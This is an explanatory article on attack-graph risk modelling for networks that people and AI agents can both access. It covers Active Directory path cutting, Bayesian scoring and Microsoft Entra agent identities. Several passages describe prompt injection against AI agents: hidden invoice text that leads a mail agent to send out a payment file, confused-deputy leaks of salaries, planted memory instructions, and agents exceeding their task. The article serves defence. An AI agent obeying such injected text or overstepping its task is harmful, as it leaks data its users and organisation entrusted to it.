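# Security risk models for systems that people and AI agents can both access

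## What an attack graph is, and how people and AI agents enter it

An attack graph is a directed graph of the steps by which an attacker can turn one foothold or privilege into another. A privilege is a right to read, change, run or control something, such as opening a folder or resetting a colleague's password. Security teams draw these graphs because a break-in seldom depends on a single flaw. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik observe that intruders typically combine exploits, which are techniques that each take advantage of one weakness. For example, if an administrator's password is saved on a test server that the whole internet can reach, an attacker has a route to everything the administrator controls. Either weakness might do no harm alone, since the server may hold nothing else of value, and outsiders could not get the password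 from a server they cannot reach.

The technique dates from the 1990s. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, by Phillips and Swiler, covered attackers inside and outside the network and looked for paths that had a high probability of success or took little effort. Red teams (staff who play the attacker) drew such graphs by hand, a process that *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* describes as error-prone and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Software now generates the graphs from lists of which machines can reach each other, how each is configured and which flaws are publicly known.

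Organisations now also give accounts and tools to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software functions. If an assistant reads a company's mail and can open its payment files, an outsider may be able to reach the payments by sending it a message, much as they might by writing to a clerk in the accounts department. An attack graph that omits either the assistant or the clerk will miss routes an attacker could take.

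### Nodes, edges and gates

*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) defines an attack graph with two kinds of node, exploits and security conditions. A security condition is a fact such as "the attacker can run programs on server 2". An edge from a condition to an exploit means that the exploit requires that condition, which is called a precondition. An edge from an exploit to a condition means that a successful exploit makes the condition true. The goal is the condition the attacker ultimately wants, and an attack path is one route from an entry point to that goal.

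Exploits normally need all of their preconditions at once, so they behave as AND nodes. In a toy network from *FASHION* (Callahan, Curry and colleagues, 2019), an attacker takes over one host only if traffic of the right type can reach it and the attacker already controls a particular neighbour. Conditions behave as OR nodes, since any one exploit that leads to a condition is enough to satisfy it.

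Attack trees, which Schneier (1999) popularised in *Attack Trees* with the example of a safe, use the same gates. The root is the goal, opening the safe, and below it are alternatives: pick the lock, cut the safe open, or learn the combination. Overhearing the combination is an AND step, because the thief must both listen to the conversation and get the owner to say the combination. An attack tree breaks one goal down into ways of reaching it, while an attack graph runs forward from what the attacker holds, can contain many goals, and lets one condition feed any number of later steps.

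Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, point out that many attack "trees" contain steps with several parents, which makes them directed acyclic graphs (arrows, no loops). These shared steps can change which attack is cheapest. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, describe an office with a turnstile and a locked door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, following an employee through the door costs $80, and a forged badge that opens both costs $100. Adding the cheapest way past each barrier gives $110, but an attacker can use the badge at both for $100. For proper trees, one pass from the leaves to the root finds the cheapest attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that with shared steps, finding a minimal attack is NP-hard,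 meaning that no known method stays fast on all large cases.

Attack graphs differ in what a node stands for. In a state graph, each node describes the whole system at one moment, including everything the attacker has gained so far. If the analyst tracks k true-or-false conditions, the graph can have up to 2^k states, or 1,024 for ten conditions and over a million for twenty. It also has a separate path for each order of the same exploits, so three unrelated exploits produce six sequences. A graph with one node per condition needs ten or twenty condition nodes, plus the exploits that connect them.

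Condition graphs stay this small because they are built on the assumption of monotonicity, which means that an attacker never gives up a privilege once gained. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025) credits this assumption with cutting generation to polynomial time, so the work grows as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially. The assumption fits a stolen administrator password fairly well but fits some AI agents badly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends just-in-time credentials, which an agent receives for a single action. If an attacker gains such a credential and it then expires, a monotone graph still shows the attacker holding it and so overstates what the attacker can reach.

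*Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) classifies 70 named types of graph. It lists 42 as sequential, meaning that edges can represent the order of steps, and 28 as purely causal, including attack trees. Of the sequential types, 30 centre on vulnerabilities or exploits, 6 on machines and other assets, and 6 on conditions. Wachter takes this as confirmation that more economical forms have replaced state graphs. In her survey, "agent" means an attacker or a defender who acts on the system. Analysts who want to include a clerk or an AI mail assistant in one of these graphs therefore have to represent them as assets, or as sets of conditions describing what they can do.

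### What makes a person or an agent a node

A principal is anything that can hold rights and act: a person's account, a service account (which a program uses), or an AI agent. An access path is a chain of privileges that lets a person or an agent reach a resource, directly or through another principal. Such a path can exist even if the server's software has no flaws.

People enter the graph through their credentials, such as passwords and security keys, and through their log-ins, because a person who signs in to a machine may leave credentials there for whoever controls it. Other people can also deceive them, for example by phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up a secret, usually with a message that looks genuine. *ATM* (2023), which proposes a query language for attack trees, gives an example that combines these: to get into a ground-station database, the attacker must gather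 information, phish somebody successfully and log in with the phished credentials. Bribery can be another human edge. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination.

An AI agent resembles a person in some of these respects and a program in others. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe agents as hybrid software, typically a language model with a memory, a set of tools and an environment that the tools act on. For an attack graph, four features count:

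- The agent often has an identity of its own, with its own keys. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that one agent may hold credentials for customer records, e-mail, cloud servers and payments simultaneously.
- It can borrow rights. Delegation means that one principal lets another act with some of its privileges, as when an employee connects an assistant to her own mailbox.
- Each tool adds outgoing edges. A tool that reads files exposes their contents to the agent; a tool that sends mail gives those contents a way out.
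- It reads text from people whom nobody has vetted. Kim and colleagues rank agents on this, from those that take in no external data to those that accept arbitrary external data.

An agent differs most from an ordinary service account in how it handles untrusted text. A conventional program stores or displays a hostile e-mail, and the attacker needs a software flaw to get further, but an agent may treat the text as an instruction. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the points in such systems where trust passes from one part to another, including from external content into the agent's context, from memory into a new session, from agent to tool, and from one agent to another. Each of these could be an edge in an attack graph. The memory edge has no close counterpart in the phishing of people, because a planted instruction can stay in storage and take effect in a later conversation.

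Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the latest payment file to a certain address. The clerk sees only the invoice, but the mail agent also reads the hidden instruction and may follow it. Kim and colleagues call the attack indirect when, as here, the attacker only controls material the agent will come across, and direct when the attacker can write into the user's own request.

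A confused deputy is a privileged program or agent that someone induces to use its rights for a person who lacks them. For example, a personnel assistant might run under its own account and be able to read every salary. A junior employee without access to the salary table asks for the figures, and the assistant provides them. The employee needs no hidden text or stolen password, because the assistant checks its own permission to read the table instead of the employee's. Prompt injection is one way to produce a confused deputy, but it can also do harm without one, for instance by making an agent write a false summary.

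An agent and its user therefore need separate nodes even when they share rights. If the analyst merges them, the graph can't represent an attacker who steers the agent without learning the user's password, and a stronger password would appear to stop that attack too. The graph may need many agent nodes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that large organisations have 45 to 100 machine identities for every human one, citing a risk list by OWASP, a software security non-profit. This figure is second-hand and counts every kind of program with credentials, so it is only an upper limit on the number of agents per human identity.

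### An employee, a mail agent and two remedies

In this invented example, an outsider wants a payment file that a company keeps. The probabilities and costs below are also invented.

One path goes through an employee. The attacker sends her a phishing message and obtains her password with probability 0.2. With the password, the attacker succeeds in logging in and opening the file with probability 0.5, since the company sometimes notices a strange device. The whole path succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

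The other path runs through the company's mail agent. The agent follows a hidden instruction with probability 0.3. If it does, it reads the file and sends it out with probability 0.6. This path succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

The attacker can try both paths. If their outcomes are independent, both fail with probability 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.738, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.262.

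A mitigation is a change that removes a step from the graph or makes it harder, at some cost. Suppose training would halve the phishing step's chance of success to 0.1 and cost 2 units, while requiring a person to approve outgoing attachments would cut the chance for the agent's sending step from 0.6 to 0.1 and cost 1 unit.

| Mitigation | Cost | Probability of a leak | Reduction | Reduction per unit of cost |
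|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.262 | – | – |
| Train the employee | 2 | 0.221 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Restrict the agent | 1 | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Both | 3 | 0.079 | 0.184 | 0.061 |

Restricting the agent reduces risk between six and seven times as much per unit as the training. This ranking holds even if one of the guesses is far off. The restriction aims to lower the probability of the sending step to 0.1, but it would still do better than the training at anything below about 0.52. Both paths end at the same file, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the comparison. If the paths led to different goals, the analyst would multiply each probability by the damage before comparing.

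The restriction limits what a deceived agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent harder to deceive. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes similar designs that limit what a successful injection can achieve by separating planning from execution and giving the agent only the rights it needs for its task.

A defence can disrupt useful services as well as cost money. In Callahan and colleagues' toy network, the simplest defence blocks all traffic from the entry point to the first host, which stops every attack but also shuts down the most valuable service. Their optimiser leaves that link open and blocks two internal ones, so the attacker can take over the first host but go no further. The link to the first host is a choke point, a node or edge through which many attack paths pass. Where a graph has no suitable choke point, defenders must look for a combination of measures.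 *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* proves that finding the smallest set of measures that makes the system safe is equivalent to minimum hitting set, a known hard problem, and offers a greedy method with a provable bound on its error.

### Three ways to score a path

The example multiplied the probabilities of successive steps. Another common approach uses only the lowest probability on the path, on the assumption that an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the rest.

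The two rules can disagree about which path is worse. Compare a path of three steps, each with probability 0.7, with a path that has a single step of 0.5:

| Path | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps of 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.7 |
| One step of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The single-step path is more dangerous if we use the product, but less dangerous if we use the minimum. Each rule is correct under a different assumption about how the steps depend on one another. The product is correct if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. The minimum is correct if one hidden factor decides every step, for example if 70% of attackers have the skill for all three steps and the other 30% can do none of them. Real attackers probably lie somewhere between these cases, so the true probability for the three-step path could be above or below the single-step path's 0.5. An analyst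 who has no idea how strongly the steps depend on one another can't rank the two paths.

An analyst can represent such dependence with a Bayesian network, in which each node's probability depends on the nodes leading into it. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe two standard cases. Let p1, p2 and so on be the probabilities that the individual exploits work. At an AND node, the probability is zero if any precondition is missing, and otherwise the product p1 × p2 × …. At an OR node, it is 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …, taken over the preconditions that hold. The exploit probabilities often come from CVSS, a public scale for the severity of software flaws, although they note that these scores estimate impact more than likelihood.

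The network is more accurate than simple multiplication when paths share a step. Suppose a hostile message gets past the mail filter with probability 0.5, and then has a 0.4 chance of succeeding against the employee and a separate 0.4 chance of succeeding against the agent. Each path has probability 0.2. Treating the two paths as independent gives a 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 chance that at least one succeeds. But the filter acts only once, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32. The network gives this figure because it represents the filter as a single node.

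The same network can also be used to reason from evidence to causes. In the payment example, suppose the file has leaked and only those two routes exist. The probability that the agent path succeeded then rises from 0.18 to 0.18 / 0.262, or 0.69, and the probability that the employee path succeeded rises to 0.38. (They add up to more than 1 because both may have succeeded.) An investigator would therefore check the agent's logs first.

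Computing these probabilities can take a lot of memory and time. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that a naive table for 40 nodes would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory, but their better algorithm handles graphs of hundreds of nodes. Callahan and colleagues found the full probability calculation far too slow for an optimiser that must rescore the network after every change. They instead average two faster measures: the total damage within the attacker's reach and the risk along the most likely path.

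### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these calculations use only edges that somebody has already entered. Muñoz-González and colleagues leave out unknown software flaws, social engineering and insiders, and note that such assumptions are common in work on attack graphs. The phishing step in the example above is social engineering, the manipulation of people, and prompt injection is the nearest equivalent for agents. An analyst can add a social engineering edge by hand, but an agent that plans its own sequence of actions may connect two tools in a way that nobody listed.

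The probabilities must also stay constant. Muñoz-González and colleagues treat them as constant because they expect changes to take days or weeks. An attack success rate, the share of attempts at one attack that succeed in a given test, is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If the mail agent follows a hidden instruction in 30% of independent attempts, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 0.97. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed even more often.

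The payment example relied heavily on the assumption that the two paths succeed or fail independently. Without it, the chance that at least one path succeeds could be as low as 0.18, if the employee path works only when the agent path does, or as high as 0.28, if the two never succeed together. Independence is harder to assume for agents than for a staff of different people, because text that manipulates one of ten assistants running the same language model is likely to manipulate the others.

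The example also assumed an outsider who wants one particular file. Schneier argues that the attacker's money, skill and appetite for risk determine which parts of a tree matter, and a graph designed for thieves will not work for someone who wants to cause disruption. A graph whose only entry point is an outsider also cannot represent an agent that exceeds its task when nobody is attacking it.

Lastly, planners can misjudge the combined benefit of mitigations by adding up their separate benefits. In the table, training and restriction together gain 0.184, slightly more than the 0.176 sum of their separate gains, because closing one route makes the other matter more. On a single path, the error is larger and in the opposite direction. Halving the injection step alone would lower the agent path by 0.09, and restricting the sending step alone would lower it by 0.15. Those reductions add up to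 0.24, more than the path's original 0.18, but the two mitigations together remove only 0.165. Schneier's safe example shows the same problem in dollars. Raising the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000 raises the cost of the cheapest attack only to $60,000, because hiring someone to make threats is then cheaper than the bribe.

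## Cutting paths between accounts in a company directory

Many organisations use Microsoft Active Directory to control access to their Windows networks. It records every user account, computer and security group (a named set of accounts that share rights), and lets administrators grant them privileges over one another. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, cites estimates that up to 90% of Fortune 500 companies rely on it and that attackers exploited it in about 90% of the breaches that the security firm Mandiant investigated.

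Access paths between accounts are often unintended. Each grant made sense to the administrator who approved it, but nobody saw what access the grants allowed together.

### The identity snowball attack

Windows networks commonly check identities with a protocol called Kerberos. When an employee, Alice, logs in, her computer uses her password to obtain a token called a ticket-granting ticket, which lets the computer act on her behalf with her privileges. The computer stores the token so that she doesn't have to keep typing her password, and uses it to request a separate service ticket for each machine she wants to reach.

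An intruder who takes over that computer can also use the stored token. The intruder looks for other machines that Alice may administer, for instance by querying the directory or searching her mail for machine names, and installs a program on them with her rights. On each new machine, the intruder collects the tokens of anyone who has logged in, or waits for someone to log in, then repeats the process. In *Heat-ray* (2009), Dunagan, Zheng and Simon named this the identity snowball attack. Smartcards don't prevent it, because the theft happens after log-in. An AI assistant that stores an employee's token would expose her to this attack in the same way her computer does.

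### Building the graph from log-ins and rights

Heat-ray is a system that proposes changes to make snowball attacks harder. Its graph has three kinds of node (computers, accounts and security groups) and four kinds of edge:

- from a computer to an account that has logged in there;
- from an account to a group it belongs to;
- from an account to a computer it may administer;
- from a group to a computer its members may administer.

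An edge from A to B means whoever controls A can control B. No step requires controlling several nodes at once (an AND step), so following the edges is enough to find everything an intruder could reach.

Dunagan and colleagues built this graph for one large organisation from 8.5 days of records in March 2007. It had 351,919 nodes, of which 197,631 were computers, and about 4.5 million edges. The log-in records came from the central Kerberos server, so an attacker who compromised a computer could not hide who had used it.

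The graph ignores when each log-in happened, which amounts to a cautious assumption that people will keep logging in to the same machines. To check that this assumption alone wasn't creating the danger, Dunagan and colleagues tried the opposite extreme, in which tokens vanish immediately after each log-in and no log-in recurs after the 8.5 days. Starting from 100 randomly chosen computers, the median intruder could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

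### Finding cuts that separate many machines

Nobody can review 4.5 million edges by hand, so Heat-ray looks for a sparse cut, a small set of edges whose removal separates many pairs of machines. In a network of 100 machines, removing one edge might isolate a single machine from the other 99, which separates 99 pairs. Removing three edges might split the network into halves of 50, which separates 2,500 pairs, or about 833 per edge. The second cut is therefore the better use of an administrator's time.

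In symbols, Heat-ray tries to minimise

Σ c(e) · d(e) / Σ x(s, t)

where c(e) is the cost of removing edge e, and d(e) is 1 if the defender removes it and 0 otherwise. The term x(s, t) is the shortest distance from machine s to machine t when each edge has length d(e). This distance is zero as long as an intact path connects the two machines, so only separated pairs count towards the denominator.

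The exact problem is NP-hard, so Heat-ray allows fractional values of d(e) and samples up to 1,000 sets of shortest paths. It estimates each edge's benefit by counting how many of these paths cross it. One pass took just under a minute. A rough estimate is enough because the administrator only needs to know which edges matter most.

### Learning which changes administrators will accept

The organisation needs some of the most dangerous edges, such as an administrator's right to upgrade the software on a server. Dunagan and colleagues count an administrator's reluctance to make a change against that change, and they estimate that reluctance from the answers to earlier proposals.

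Every edge starts with a cost of 1. In each round, Heat-ray presents 900 proposals: 300 single edges, 300 sets of edges that leave one node, and 300 sets that enter one node. The sets let an administrator withdraw all of a group's rights at once. The administrator can answer each proposal with "cut", "keep", or "no opinion".

A refusal implies that the cost exceeds the benefit, and an acceptance implies that it doesn't. If an edge has a benefit of 40, then "keep" asks for an estimated cost of at least 41 and "cut" for at most 39. The system fits a formula to these constraints as well as it can:

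c(e) = w · f(e) + w₀

Here f(e) is a list of 12 counts that describe the edge's surroundings, such as how many machines point to its starting node. The weights w and w₀ are learned with a support vector machine, a standard technique for separating two classes of examples. The formula then gives a cost to every edge in the graph, including the millions that no administrator has looked at, and the next search for cuts uses those costs.

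The 12 features only count connections, so two edges with the same counts get the same cost, even if payroll depends on one and the other is left over from a finished project.

Many changes caused users little disruption. Some rights belonged to people who had changed jobs, and some machines gave administrative rights to groups with thousands of members when only a few people needed them. Other edges came from automated tasks that logged in to many machines with one powerful account and left its token on all of them. Such a task can instead create a temporary local account on each machine and delete it afterwards. Dunagan and colleagues changed one script in this way with fewer than 20 lines of new code. An AI agent that works across many machines under one powerful account would create the same kind of edge, and the same remedy should help.

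### What Heat-ray achieved in one organisation

The evaluation used 1,000 randomly chosen computers as starting points for an intruder. Before any changes, 981 of them gave access to more than 1,000 other machines. One round of Heat-ray reduced that number to 453, and ten rounds reduced it to 41, a fall of 96%. The first round needed only nine removals of group rights and 69 changes to scripts.

Simpler rules did much worse, even with a similar number of proposals:

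| Changes applied | Starting points that reach over 1,000 machines |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Restrict powerful accounts to one machine each | over 776 |
| Remove rights from the 167 most exposed groups | over 503 |
| Both rules together | over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

These rules rank an account or group by its own connections, for example by multiplying the number of members in a group by the number of machines it controls. The rankings don't take into account whether an intruder could use another route that avoids that account or group.

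Most of the gain seems to come from the search for cuts, with learned costs helping mainly in the middle rounds. When every cost was kept at 1, the number of dangerous starting points left was on average only 2.6% higher than with learned costs in the first two rounds. The gap averaged 21.4% over the next six rounds and fell to 7% in the last two, when few acceptable changes remained. The learned costs also misclassified about a fifth of the labelled edges outside the training sample when sorting them into "cut" and "keep".

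The ten rounds took less than three hours, most of it spent reading proposals. Of the 9,000 proposals, 1,745 counted as acceptable. However, the answers followed guidelines that the researchers had written after working with the organisation's administrators. Real administrators might be less consistent, and they would have to check with the people affected. The researchers also calculated the 96% on the graph with the accepted changes applied, so it doesn't measure how often real intruders would fail.

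### A defender with a fixed budget

Heat-ray tries to protect the whole network, including ordinary desktops. Later work mostly focuses on the Domain Admin account, which controls the entire directory. This account is also the usual target in BloodHound, a widely used program that maps directories and finds the shortest attack paths.

Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, model the defence as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other sees it before responding. The defender can block a limited number of edges by withdrawing access or adding monitoring. If checking and blocking an edge takes an hour, one working day buys eight blocks. The attacker sees the policy, picks an entry point and takes the path with the highest chance of success. The defender's problem is

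min over B of max over p of ∏ (1 − f(e)) · (1 − B(e)), subject to Σ B(e) ≤ b

where p is any path from an entry point to Domain Admin, and the product covers the edges on that path. The attacker fails at edge e with probability f(e) even if nobody blocks it. B(e) is the probability that the defender blocks the edge, and b is the budget. For an edge that the organisation can't do without, B(e) must be 0.

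Standard shortest-path algorithms can quickly find the attacker's best path, because taking the negative logarithm of each factor turns the product into a sum. Choosing what to block is harder for the defender because each block can change which path is best.

### Two blocks on a six-node graph

A small example from Guo and colleagues shows how this works. Node 0 is Domain Admin, and the attacker can enter at node 3, 4 or 5. All three routes end with the edge 1→0, which is the only edge the defender can't block. The success rates in the appendix correspond to a failure probability of 0.2 on 4→1 and 0.05 on every other edge. Without any blocks, the routes therefore succeed with these probabilities:

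- 5→1→0: 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.903
- 3→2→1→0: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857
- 4→1→0: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.760

The attacker uses the best route that remains:

| Edges blocked | Best remaining entry point | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.903 |
| 2→1 | 5 | 0.903 |
| 4→1 | 5 | 0.903 |
| 5→1 | 3 | 0.857 |
| 2→1 and 4→1 | 5 | 0.903 |
| 4→1 and 5→1 | 3 | 0.857 |
| 2→1 and 5→1 | 4 | 0.760 |
| All three | – | 0 |

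If only two connections can be blocked, the best fixed choice is 2→1 and 5→1, which leaves the attacker a 0.76 chance of success. Blocking 2→1 alone has no effect because the attacker wasn't going to use that route, but once 5→1 is blocked, it lowers the attacker's chance by almost 0.1. Blocking 4→1 has no effect alone or with just one of the other blocks, but when both are in place, it lowers the attacker's chance from 0.76 to zero. An administrator who tested each change separately would conclude that two of the three were pointless.

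The defender can do better by blocking two of the three edges at random and leaving the third open. The open edge is 2→1 with probability 0.325, 4→1 with probability 0.366 and 5→1 with probability 0.309. Every route then succeeds with probability 0.279 (for the route from node 3, this is 0.857 × 0.325), so the attacker has no reason to prefer any of them. This cuts the risk from 0.76 to 0.279 without blocking any more edges.

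This gain depends heavily on what the attacker can see. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but not which edge is currently open, and tries only one route. An attacker who could see the open edge, or try all three routes, would succeed with probability 0.84, which is worse for the defender than the fixed choice. Automated attackers may well be able to make several attempts with little effort. Random blocking also seems more practical for monitoring than for access rights, since few employees could work with permissions that changed from day to day.

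The value of a block also depends on how the attacker gets in. In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier version of the game in which the entry point is random, because it depends on who falls for a phishing message. The defender minimises the attacker's average success over all entry points. On the six-node graph, that average is 0.840 without any blocks. Blocking 2→1 alone would reduce it by about a third, to 0.554, although the same block does nothing against an attacker who can choose the entry point.

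Choosing blocks one at a time can also fail under this rule. In another small graph from the 2021 work, three entry points all lead to one junction, and two equally short routes run from the junction to Domain Admin. Blocking only one of these routes gains nothing. A greedy defender, who always picks the single best next block, therefore uses a budget of two blocks on two of the entry points, which leaves the attacker's average success at 0.286. Blocking both routes would have reduced it to zero.

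### What makes the game hard, and why directories may be easier

Trying every combination of edges isn't feasible. In a graph with 18,795 edges, the smaller of two test graphs that Guo and colleagues made with the same generator, there are more than 10³⁶ ways to choose ten edges. They prove that finding the best defence is NP-hard for both fixed and random blocking, even if no attack path exceeds a fixed length. The 2021 work shows that, in its own version of the game, short paths and a small budget are not enough to make the problem easy.

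Cutting paths may be easier in directory graphs because they resemble trees. Companies often organise a directory like their staff chart, with one branch for marketing and another for human resources, and exceptions add a few edges between branches. Guo and colleagues use this structure in two methods. One solves the problem piece by piece along a tree-like version of the graph. Its worst-case running time grows linearly with the number of nodes but exponentially as the graph becomes less like a tree.

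The other method relies on most nodes having at most one outgoing edge that helps the attacker. These nodes form chains in which the attacker has no choices. One block closes a chain, and it works best on the last edge that the defender is allowed to block, because there it also stops anyone who joins the chain partway along. The program can then replace each chain with a single step, which leaves a much smaller problem for standard optimisation software. With a budget of five on the larger of the two graphs, this method took 0.06 seconds, compared with more than four hours for the piece-by-piece method.

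These are the attacker's average success rates over ten trials on each graph:

| Graph (nodes) | Budget | Greedy blocks | Best fixed blocks | Random blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2000 (5,997) | 5 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.335 |
| R2000 | 10 | 0.499 | 0.263 | 0.266 |
| R4000 (12,001) | 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.179 |
| R4000 | 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 | 0.023 |
| ADS10 (3,015) | 5 | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.300 |
| ADS10 | 10 | 0.448 | 0.315 | 0.190 |

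The random column shows the better result from two approximate methods, so its values can be slightly higher than those for the best fixed choice. On R4000, the greedy defender gains nothing from five extra blocks, while the best fixed defence cuts the attacker's success by more than two thirds. This is the six-node problem on a larger scale, because no single block helps while equally good routes remain.

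All three graphs are synthetic because real directories are sensitive. Guo and colleagues generated them with two public programs and set the failure rates themselves, at 0.2 for edges that depend on a log-in session and 0.05 for the rest. They also made edges near Domain Admin less likely to be blockable. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the absolute success rates.

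Real directories may be less tree-like than these synthetic graphs, which have between three and a little over four edges per node. The organisation in the Heat-ray study had almost 13, and a real directory that Ngo examined had between nine and ten. Many of those extra edges may be useless to an attacker heading for Domain Admin, in which case the fast method could still work, but the synthetic tests can't show whether it would.

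### Asking administrators to choose a cut

In the budget game, the list of blockable edges is given. In practice, somebody has to find out which rights the organisation can do without, and a single refusal can seriously weaken the defence. If the administrator in the six-node example won't allow the defender to block 5→1, the attacker still has a 0.903 chance of success whatever else the defender does. With a budget of two fixed blocks, a refusal to block 4→1 would not raise the attacker's chance.

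Ngo argues that models which need every answer about the edges in advance are impractical, because an administrator would have to check each edge by hand. Microsoft recommends sorting accounts and machines into tiers, with the most powerful in tier 0, and letting control run only downwards. Tier 0 administrators should also avoid logging in to ordinary workstations, where they would leave credentials behind. If everyone followed these rules and every node had a clear tier, a defender could just delete the edges that run upwards. But roles overlap and people receive temporary access, so it is often unclear which edges are mistakes.

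Ngo proposes a program that shows the administrator one complete attack path at a time and asks which of its edges to remove. It repeats this with the remaining paths until none connects the attacker's starting point to the target, or until it reaches a limit on questions. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible.

To test this, Ngo simulates the administrator with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

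Pr(e | p) = conf(e) / Σ conf(e′)

The sum covers all edges on path p, and conf(e) is a score for how safe it seems to remove edge e. If a path contains an outdated right with a score of 0.9 and two other edges with scores of 0.3 each, the simulated administrator removes the outdated right 60% of the time.

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally hard, but a greedy approach has a guarantee here that it lacks in the budget game. Ngo values each cut by the number of attack paths it destroys, so a cut can only become less valuable as other cuts remove some of its paths. In the budget game, a cut can become more valuable as the attacker runs out of alternatives. The guarantee is loose, allowing about 14 times the minimum number of questions for 16 attack paths. On the small synthetic graphs where Ngo could calculate the optimum, the greedy approach came within 0.1% of it.

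The tests used 13 synthetic graphs and one real directory with 125,444 nodes and about 1.2 million edges. On the real directory, the best method needed about 17.5 questions on average with a limit of 20, and about 18.5 with a limit of 30. A defender free to choose which edges to remove would have needed to remove only eight, so leaving the choice to the simulated administrator more than doubled the number of cuts. The paths averaged fewer than three edges, which should make each question fairly quick to answer. Ngo had to guess the tiers in this directory from account flags and machine names, because the organisation's own rules were confidential.

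Ngo also compared the method, which shows whole paths, with an earlier one in which each question is about a single edge and "keep" is an allowed answer. On three synthetic graphs of 10,070 nodes, with at most ten questions, the whole-path method removed every attack path in 459, 504 and 487 of 512 trials, while the single-edge method did so in 144, 96 and 96.

The design of this comparison favours the new method because the simulated administrator has to remove an edge from every path. A real administrator may find that every edge on a path is necessary. In that case, the claim that enough questions will always disconnect the target fails, and Ngo acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis that some edges can't be removed. A trial with real administrators who could refuse to remove edges would be much stronger evidence.

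Like Heat-ray, another of Ngo's models learns from each answer. It shows the administrator one edge with a description of its security features, then applies the decision to every edge with the same features. This could save a lot of work, but one careless answer would also affect many edges.

For paths that nobody is willing to cut, Ngo studies where to place honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Employees keep all their rights, but the path stays open, so the defence works only if the intruder touches a decoy and the security team responds before the intruder reaches Domain Admin.

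## BloodHound's map of people and Microsoft Entra agents

BloodHound turns an organisation's real accounts and permissions into an attack graph. Each node is an object such as a user, a group or a device, and each edge is a relationship such as membership or administrative control. According to documentation from SpecterOps, which makes BloodHound, edges always point in the direction of compromise or further privilege. Ngo describes this kind of analysis as standard industry practice and cites Atkinson (2025) for an estimate that about 70% of users in surveyed networks have at least one path to tier 0. The estimate probably comes from SpecterOps itself, since Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* identifies a Jared Atkinson as the company's chief technology officer.

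Some attacks need several permissions at once, which would normally require an AND step. SpecterOps explains that BloodHound looks for the whole combination in advance and draws it as one "composite edge", so an analyst can still find paths by following edges one at a time.

In July 2026, SpecterOps announced an extension that adds Microsoft's AI agents to the map. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes it as a preview. Every extension comes with a file that defines its new types of node and edge. According to SpecterOps, the file also marks whether an attacker can move along each type of edge, and it can specify which nodes count as principals.

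### How Microsoft gives an agent an account

Microsoft Entra ID is the cloud counterpart of Active Directory, and each organisation has its own separate directory in it, called a tenant. Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft has now released for general use, adds four kinds of object for agents:

- An agent identity blueprint is the template for one kind of agent, such as a sales assistant.
- A blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside a particular tenant and creates agent identities there.
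- An agent identity is the account that an individual agent uses. It can hold roles and permissions.
- An agent user is an optional second account for systems that only accept ordinary user accounts. It can have a mailbox, for example.

Microsoft explains that an agent identity has no credentials of its own. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential, such as a certificate or a secret string, and receives a temporary token for one agent identity. It then exchanges that token for one that gives access to the service the agent needs. On another page, Microsoft describes each agent as having its own credentials, but Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that testers could add credentials only to the blueprint, which supports the first account.

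An agent identity can also inherit a permission, but only if the blueprint lists it as inheritable and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal. Compass Security found that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity itself, so an auditor who looks only there will underestimate what the agent can do. Semperis, an identity security company, reports that Microsoft recently added fields for inherited permissions to the test version of its data model.

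### Whose rights the agent uses

When an employee opens a file directly, the file service checks her account. When she asks an agent to open it, two identities are involved. The invoking identity belongs to whoever gives the agent a task, and the acting identity is what the agent uses to carry it out.

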